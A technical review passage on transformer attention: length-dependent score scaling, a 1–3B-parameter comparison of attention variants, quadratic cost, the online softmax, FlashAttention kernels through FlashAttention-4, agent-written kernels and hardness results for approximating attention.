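Hayase and Karakida tested that last point on Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on up to 8,192 tokens and multiplies scores by a logarithmic factor beyond that length. They raised this factor to different powers, and perplexity was lowest at a power of 2.5 for texts of 16,384 tokens and 2.0 for texts of 32,768. Estimates of the best power from the attention scores alone were about 2.3 and 1.75. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers on a model with 124 million parameters, where the best power was only 0.35 to 0.46.

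This second result is weaker evidence against the logarithm than it seems. Their curve had no constant term, while Nakanishi's fit included one, and a straight line with a positive constant can look like a lower power. The range was also narrow, because $\log n$ grows by a factor of only 1.67 between 64 and 1,024 keys.

### A controlled comparison at 1 to 3 billion parameters

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to the transformer under identical conditions. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024, with no tuning for individual methods. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 language tests, which had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points across three baseline runs from different random starting points. The researchers then trained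 some of the variants, most of them once, at 3 billion parameters.

| Change to attention | Accuracy at 1.2B (%) | Difference at 1.2B | Difference at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified softmax | 49.22 | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| Query-key normalization | 48.82 | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Scores capped at ±50 | 48.54 | +0.25 | not run |
| None (baseline) | 48.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 42.08 | −6.21 | training failed |
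| Sigmoid in place of softmax | 32.17 | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The rectified softmax, called Softpick, subtracts $1/n$ from every weight and sets negative results to zero. It is the only change in the table whose gain at 1.2 billion parameters remained significant after a correction for testing 19 changes. Query-key normalization had no significant effect after that correction, though it did better than the baseline in a separate comparison with three runs of each ($p = 0.015$). Because the baseline trained stably at both sizes, the comparison could not measure the main benefit of normalization, which is to prevent failures. The cap made no clear difference, as expected, because scores almost never reached 50.

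Scalable-Softmax probably did poorly largely because of how Zhao and colleagues implemented it. Their starting value of $s$, 1.19, multiplies the scores by about 8.3 at 1,024 tokens, whereas standard attention multiplies them by $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. They describe the two factors as matching because $1/8.3 = 0.12$, but 0.12 is the number Scalable-Softmax divides by. The scores therefore started about 8 times as large as in the baseline if their code kept the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and about 66 times as large if it did not.

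An initial multiplier 8 times too large does not necessarily prevent training, since Nakanishi's variant with $s$ fixed at 1, whose multiplier reaches 6.9, trained well at 162 million parameters. An initial multiplier 66 times too large could easily saturate the softmax. Zhao and colleagues also kept $s$ from falling below 0.5, whereas the value that preserved the average size of the scores when Nakanishi added the method to an already trained model was 0.168. Zhao and colleagues' network could still have compensated by shrinking its query and key matrices, but its initial scale was far from what it needed. At 3 billion parameters, the gradients grew about sixtyfold between steps 4,000 and 5,600, and training failed soon afterwards.

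Even a correct implementation would have been unlikely to show a benefit here, because the models were trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens and the tests did not examine longer texts. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether length-dependent scaling helps with longer texts, which is its intended use.

A smaller increase in the scores did help in another study. In *Learning to Focus*, Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) multiplied all scores by 2.5 regardless of length and called the method Focal Attention. Across models of 400 million to 9.5 billion parameters, it matched the standard model's accuracy with up to 42% fewer parameters. At 2.7 billion parameters and 315 billion training tokens, the Focal Attention model averaged 58.0% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 55.8% for the standard model. It reached the standard model's final accuracy after 210 billion tokens, a third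 less data. After further training on texts of 32,768 tokens, it also did better on most groups of long-text tasks, especially retrieval and learning from examples in the prompt.

All of these models, including the standard ones, used query-key normalization. This prevents a network from sharpening its attention by making queries and keys longer, except through the learned multipliers applied after the normalization, so a scale factor designed for random vectors may leave the attention weights too even. The gain is therefore evidence that $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is too small for normalized queries and keys, and it may not carry over to models without normalization. Models that computed their own factor in each layer did less well, with an average accuracy of 56.7%.

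## Quadratic cost and fused kernels, 2018 to 2026

Adjusting the scale factor takes almost no computation, but the work of scoring every pair of positions grows with the square of the text's length. This was not yet a concern in 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues compared a self-attention layer with its alternatives for a sequence of $n$ tokens represented by vectors of width $d$, leaving out constant factors.

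| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional, window of $k$ tokens | $k n d^2$ | 1 | $\log_k n$ |
| Self-attention limited to $r$ neighbours | $r n d$ | 1 | $n/r$ |

Self-attention takes fewer operations than recurrence when the sequence length $n$ is smaller than the width $d$, as it usually was in translation. At width 512, a sentence of 50 tokens takes about 1.3 million operations with self-attention and 13 million with recurrence. At 8,192 tokens, self-attention takes 16 times as many operations as recurrence.

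The comparison leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values and mix the heads' outputs. Applying these matrices takes $4nd^2$ multiplications, while the scores and weighted averages take $2n^2d$. The quadratic part is therefore larger only above $n = 2d$, or 1,024 tokens in the standard 2017 model. For very long sequences, Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each position attend only to its neighbours, but left this for future work.

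### Arithmetic, memory and stored keys

For one head of width 128, computing the scores takes $128n^2$ multiplications and as many additions. Averaging the values takes the same number of each. A straightforward program also stores all $n^2$ scores, at two bytes each.

| Sequence length | Operations | Score table | Queries, keys, values and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 34 billion | 134 MB | 8 MB |
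| 131,072 | 8.8 trillion | 34 GB | 134 MB |

A sequence 16 times as long needs 256 times as much arithmetic and memory for attention scores. At 131,072 tokens, the score tables for three heads would not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

The table of scores slows attention down even when it fits in memory. A program that runs each step separately writes the scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. At 8,192 tokens, each of these four transfers moves 134 megabytes. An A100 GPU with a memory bandwidth of 2 trillion bytes per second takes about 0.27 milliseconds to move the data, but only 0.11 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at its peak rate. A program that never stored the table could be much faster without doing less arithmetic.

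Generating text also requires the model to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reread them for every new token. At 131,072 tokens, the keys and values of one head take 67 megabytes per layer, and those of 32 heads take 2.1 gigabytes. Many models therefore let several query heads share one set of keys and values. According to *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. This sharing reduces the stored data to a quarter but does not change the number of scores.

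### The online softmax

To avoid storing the table, a program has to process the keys in pieces. The softmax complicates this because each weight depends on a sum over all keys. In practice, computing the weights also requires the largest score in the row. Programs subtract it from every score before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a score of 89 or more is too large for the usual number formats. The subtraction divides the numerator and denominator of each weight by the same factor, so the weights don't change.

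*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018) showed how to compute the softmax's maximum and its sum of exponentials in a single pass. The method keeps a running maximum and a running sum, subtracting the current maximum from each score before exponentiating. When a larger score arrives, the method multiplies the old sum by $e^{m - m'}$, where $m$ is the old maximum and $m'$ the new one, and adds the new term. Milakov and Gimelshein applied this to the softmax alone, where it reduced memory accesses from four to three per score and ran up to 1.3 times as fast on a V100 GPU. They also noted that merging the softmax with the layer before it would save more memory accesses but be harder.

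Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, extended the method to attention by rescaling the output as well. For each query, the program keeps the maximum $m$, the sum $\ell$ and an output $o$ that it has not yet divided by the sum. A block $B$ of keys with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$ changes them as follows:

$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in B} s_j\right)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j - m'}$$

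$$o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j - m'}\,v_j$$

The calculation starts with $m = -\infty$, $\ell = 0$ and $o = 0$, and the final output is $o/\ell$.

The earlier worked example had scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the program receives them in reverse order: first 0 and 1, with values (1, 1) and (0, 1), then 2, with value (1, 0).

| Scores processed | $m$ | $\ell$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
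| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | (0.368, 1.368) |
| then 2 | 2 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 1 = 1.503 | (1.135, 0.503) |

The weight of the last key is 1/1.503 = 0.665, and the output is (0.755, 0.335). Both agree with the direct calculation, although the program never held all three scores at once.

Rabe and Staats measured the saving with one head on a TPU, Google's AI chip. At 16,384 tokens, the memory needed beyond inputs and outputs fell from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes. The standard program ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, while theirs processed 1,048,576. That took 45.2 seconds, about 16 times the 2.82 seconds needed for a quarter of the length, so time still grew quadratically.

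Their program was no faster than the standard one. At 16,384 tokens it ran 13% slower, and 35% slower when it also computed gradients. They suggested that standard attention already balanced its use of a TPU's arithmetic and memory bandwidth. After their first draft, they learned that Jang and colleagues had postponed the division in the same way in 2019, to reduce data traffic between chips.

### FlashAttention

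In 2022 Tri Dao and four colleagues published FlashAttention, which made the saving in memory traffic pay off on GPUs. It is a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does all the steps of attention without writing the score table to main memory. It relies on a small, fast memory on the chip itself, close to the arithmetic units:

1. Load a block of queries into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of keys and values, and compute the scores between the two blocks.
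3. Update $m$, $\ell$ and $o$ for each query, and discard the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining keys, then write each query's output and the single number $L = m + \log \ell$ to main memory.

During training, the backward pass needs the attention weights again to compute the gradients. FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries, the keys and the saved row statistics, as Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026) explain in *FLAMIA*. For each block, it recalculates the scores $s_{ij}$ and then the weights $p_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the saved statistic for row $i$.

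One term in the gradient still seems to require a whole row of the table. Let $y_i$ be the output for query $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient of the error with respect to it. The softmax derivative gives the gradient for a score as

$$p_{ij}\left(g_i \cdot v_j - \sum_k p_{ik}\, g_i \cdot v_k\right).$$

The sum runs over all keys, but it equals $g_i \cdot y_i$ because $y_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The program can therefore compute the sum once per query from two vectors of width $d$ and then work block by block. Recomputing the scores raises the number of matrix multiplications in the backward pass from four to five.

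FlashAttention computes the same function as the 2017 formula, apart from rounding. Its memory use grows linearly with sequence length, but its arithmetic still grows quadratically, and in training it does slightly more arithmetic than standard attention. It still ran two to three times as fast as the standard implementation in the PyTorch software library, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

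### Successors on newer GPUs

FlashAttention-2 also divided the work along the sequence, which kept more of the GPU busy. FlashAttention-3 overlapped the softmax with the matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. It ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 and reached 740 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

On Hopper GPUs, the matrix multiplications in attention took twice as long as the exponentials, according to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). The B200, a GPU from the next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left that of exponentials unchanged, so the two take equally long. The exponentials therefore became a bottleneck, since any exponential that does not overlap with a multiplication delays the result.

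FlashAttention-4 works on two blocks of queries in turn, computing the softmax for one while the tensor cores multiply matrices for the other. It also computes some exponentials on the GPU's ordinary multiply-add units. It writes each of these as a power of two, $2^x$, and splits it into $2^{\lfloor x \rfloor}$ and $2^{x - \lfloor x \rfloor}$. The first factor only changes the exponent bits of the number, and a cubic polynomial approximates the second. The polynomial's relative error is at most 0.00009, far below the 0.004 from rounding the result to 16 bits. The kernel uses the polynomial for 10 to 25% of the entries in a row.

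The third change skips most of the rescaling in the online softmax. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row doesn't change the weights, as long as the exponentials stay within range. FlashAttention-4 therefore keeps the old maximum until a new score exceeds it by more than a set margin. In the backward pass, traffic to on-chip memory is the tighter limit, so Zadouri and colleagues had pairs of thread blocks share the data they load.

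The kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, or 71% of the theoretical maximum, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuDNN library. The bottleneck in computing exponentials may be partly temporary, since the later B300 computes them at twice the rate.

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* describes a kernel that eliminates the running maximum. Without a causal mask (which hides later tokens), the kernel subtracts a constant fixed in advance, so it needs no rescaling. With a mask, it subtracts the largest score in the first block of keys and recomputes a block of queries if a numerical check fails. It was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 cases. Unmasked forward passes were 13.0% faster, but masked forward passes, which language models use, were 1.5% slower. In one profile of the unmasked kernel,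 the tensor cores were active for 2,048 of 2,125 cycles, so better scheduling could gain less than 4% at the same clock speed.

Using fewer bits per number can speed up attention further, but with some loss of accuracy. Velikonivtsev and colleagues' 8-bit kernels ran 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best alternative on a B200 for combined forward and backward passes, and training a billion-parameter model with them raised the loss only slightly. They had to guard against information leaking past the mask, which can happen because low-precision formats let groups of numbers share a scale, so a later token can change the rounding of earlier ones. Hu's *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reached up to 2.13 times the 16-bit speed in unmasked forward passes with 4-bit numbers, but every training run that used the 4-bit format MXFP4 for both attention weights and values diverged.

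AI agents now write competitive attention kernels too. At NVIDIA, Chen and colleagues let a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on the forward pass for seven days without human intervention. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The last was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 with a causal mask, but without a mask the difference on shorter sequences was within measurement noise. The agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code. The researchers tested the kernel on the configurations the agent had optimised it for, so the gain may be smaller on others. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of uses, and people steered their agent with short questions. Its Blackwell kernel averaged 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4 over all their scenarios, but 1.10 times on input shapes taken from production.

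### Whether quadratic time is necessary

All these kernels still compute a score for every pair that the mask allows. In 2023, Alman and Song studied when a faster method exists for key dimensions that grow like $\log n$. They proved that if the entries of queries and keys are small enough to keep all scores well below $\log n$, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time. Once scores can reach the order of $\log n$, probably no algorithm can guarantee an error below $n^{-C}$, for some constant $C$, in truly subquadratic time, meaning time proportional to $n^{2-q}$ for some fixed $q > 0$. This threshold fits the earlier calculation that a key needs a lead of about $\log n$ to keep half of the weight among $n$ keys.

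Because the constant $C$ could be large, the theorem did not exclude a linear-time algorithm with an error of $n^{-100}$, which would be exact for any practical purpose. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues closed this gap in September 2026 with *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They showed that, for values between 0 and 1, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 on all inputs. An algorithm that always answers 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

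Both proofs start from the problem of finding an approximately closest pair between two sets of $n$ binary vectors. The queries encode one set and the keys encode the other, so that closer vectors get higher scores, and the values are chosen so that the output reveals a close pair. A fast algorithm for attention would then find close pairs quickly.

The hardness of that problem rested on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with at most $k$ variables per clause can be made true. It states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT with $N$ variables in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster than this for every fixed $k$, so SETH is false. Lance Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational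 Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of SETH may still be true.

The orthogonal vectors hypothesis, one of those consequences, can replace SETH as the assumption. It holds that, given two sets of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones with dimension proportional to $\log n$, no truly subquadratic algorithm can always decide whether some vector in one set has a dot product of zero with some vector in the other. In November 2026, Huang and Chen noted in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that Alman and Song's proof passes through this problem and therefore still holds under the weaker hypothesis. They did not mention the September result, but it builds on the same closest-pair theorem and should also hold under the weaker hypothesis. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis is itself unproved, and the failure of SETH has removed one reason to believe it.

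Huang and Chen also found faster algorithms for key dimensions that stay fixed as $n$ grows. Their running time is proportional to $n^{2 - 2/(\lfloor d_k/2 \rfloor + 1)}$, apart from logarithmic and similar factors. This is nearly linear for dimensions 2 and 3 and $n^{4/3}$ for 4 and 5, but the exponent is 1.97 at the usual dimension of 128. For 131,072 tokens, that would reduce the work by about 30% compared with quadratic time, but the omitted factors could easily outweigh the reduction.

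These worst-case lower bounds imply that any much faster algorithm fails on some queries and keys, but a trained model may never produce those inputs. Haverbeck and colleagues accept that fast approximations can work well on typical inputs and conclude that such methods must exploit structure in the data. The same limit applies to methods that search the stored keys during text generation. Even if a few keys hold most of the weight and the algorithm can process the keys in advance, it cannot guarantee finding such a small set in truly sublinear time per token.

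DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses a low-compute ranking step to select 512 stored entries per query in 21 of its layers, and another 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The ranking step still scans the context for each new token, so total work remains quadratic, but with a much smaller constant.
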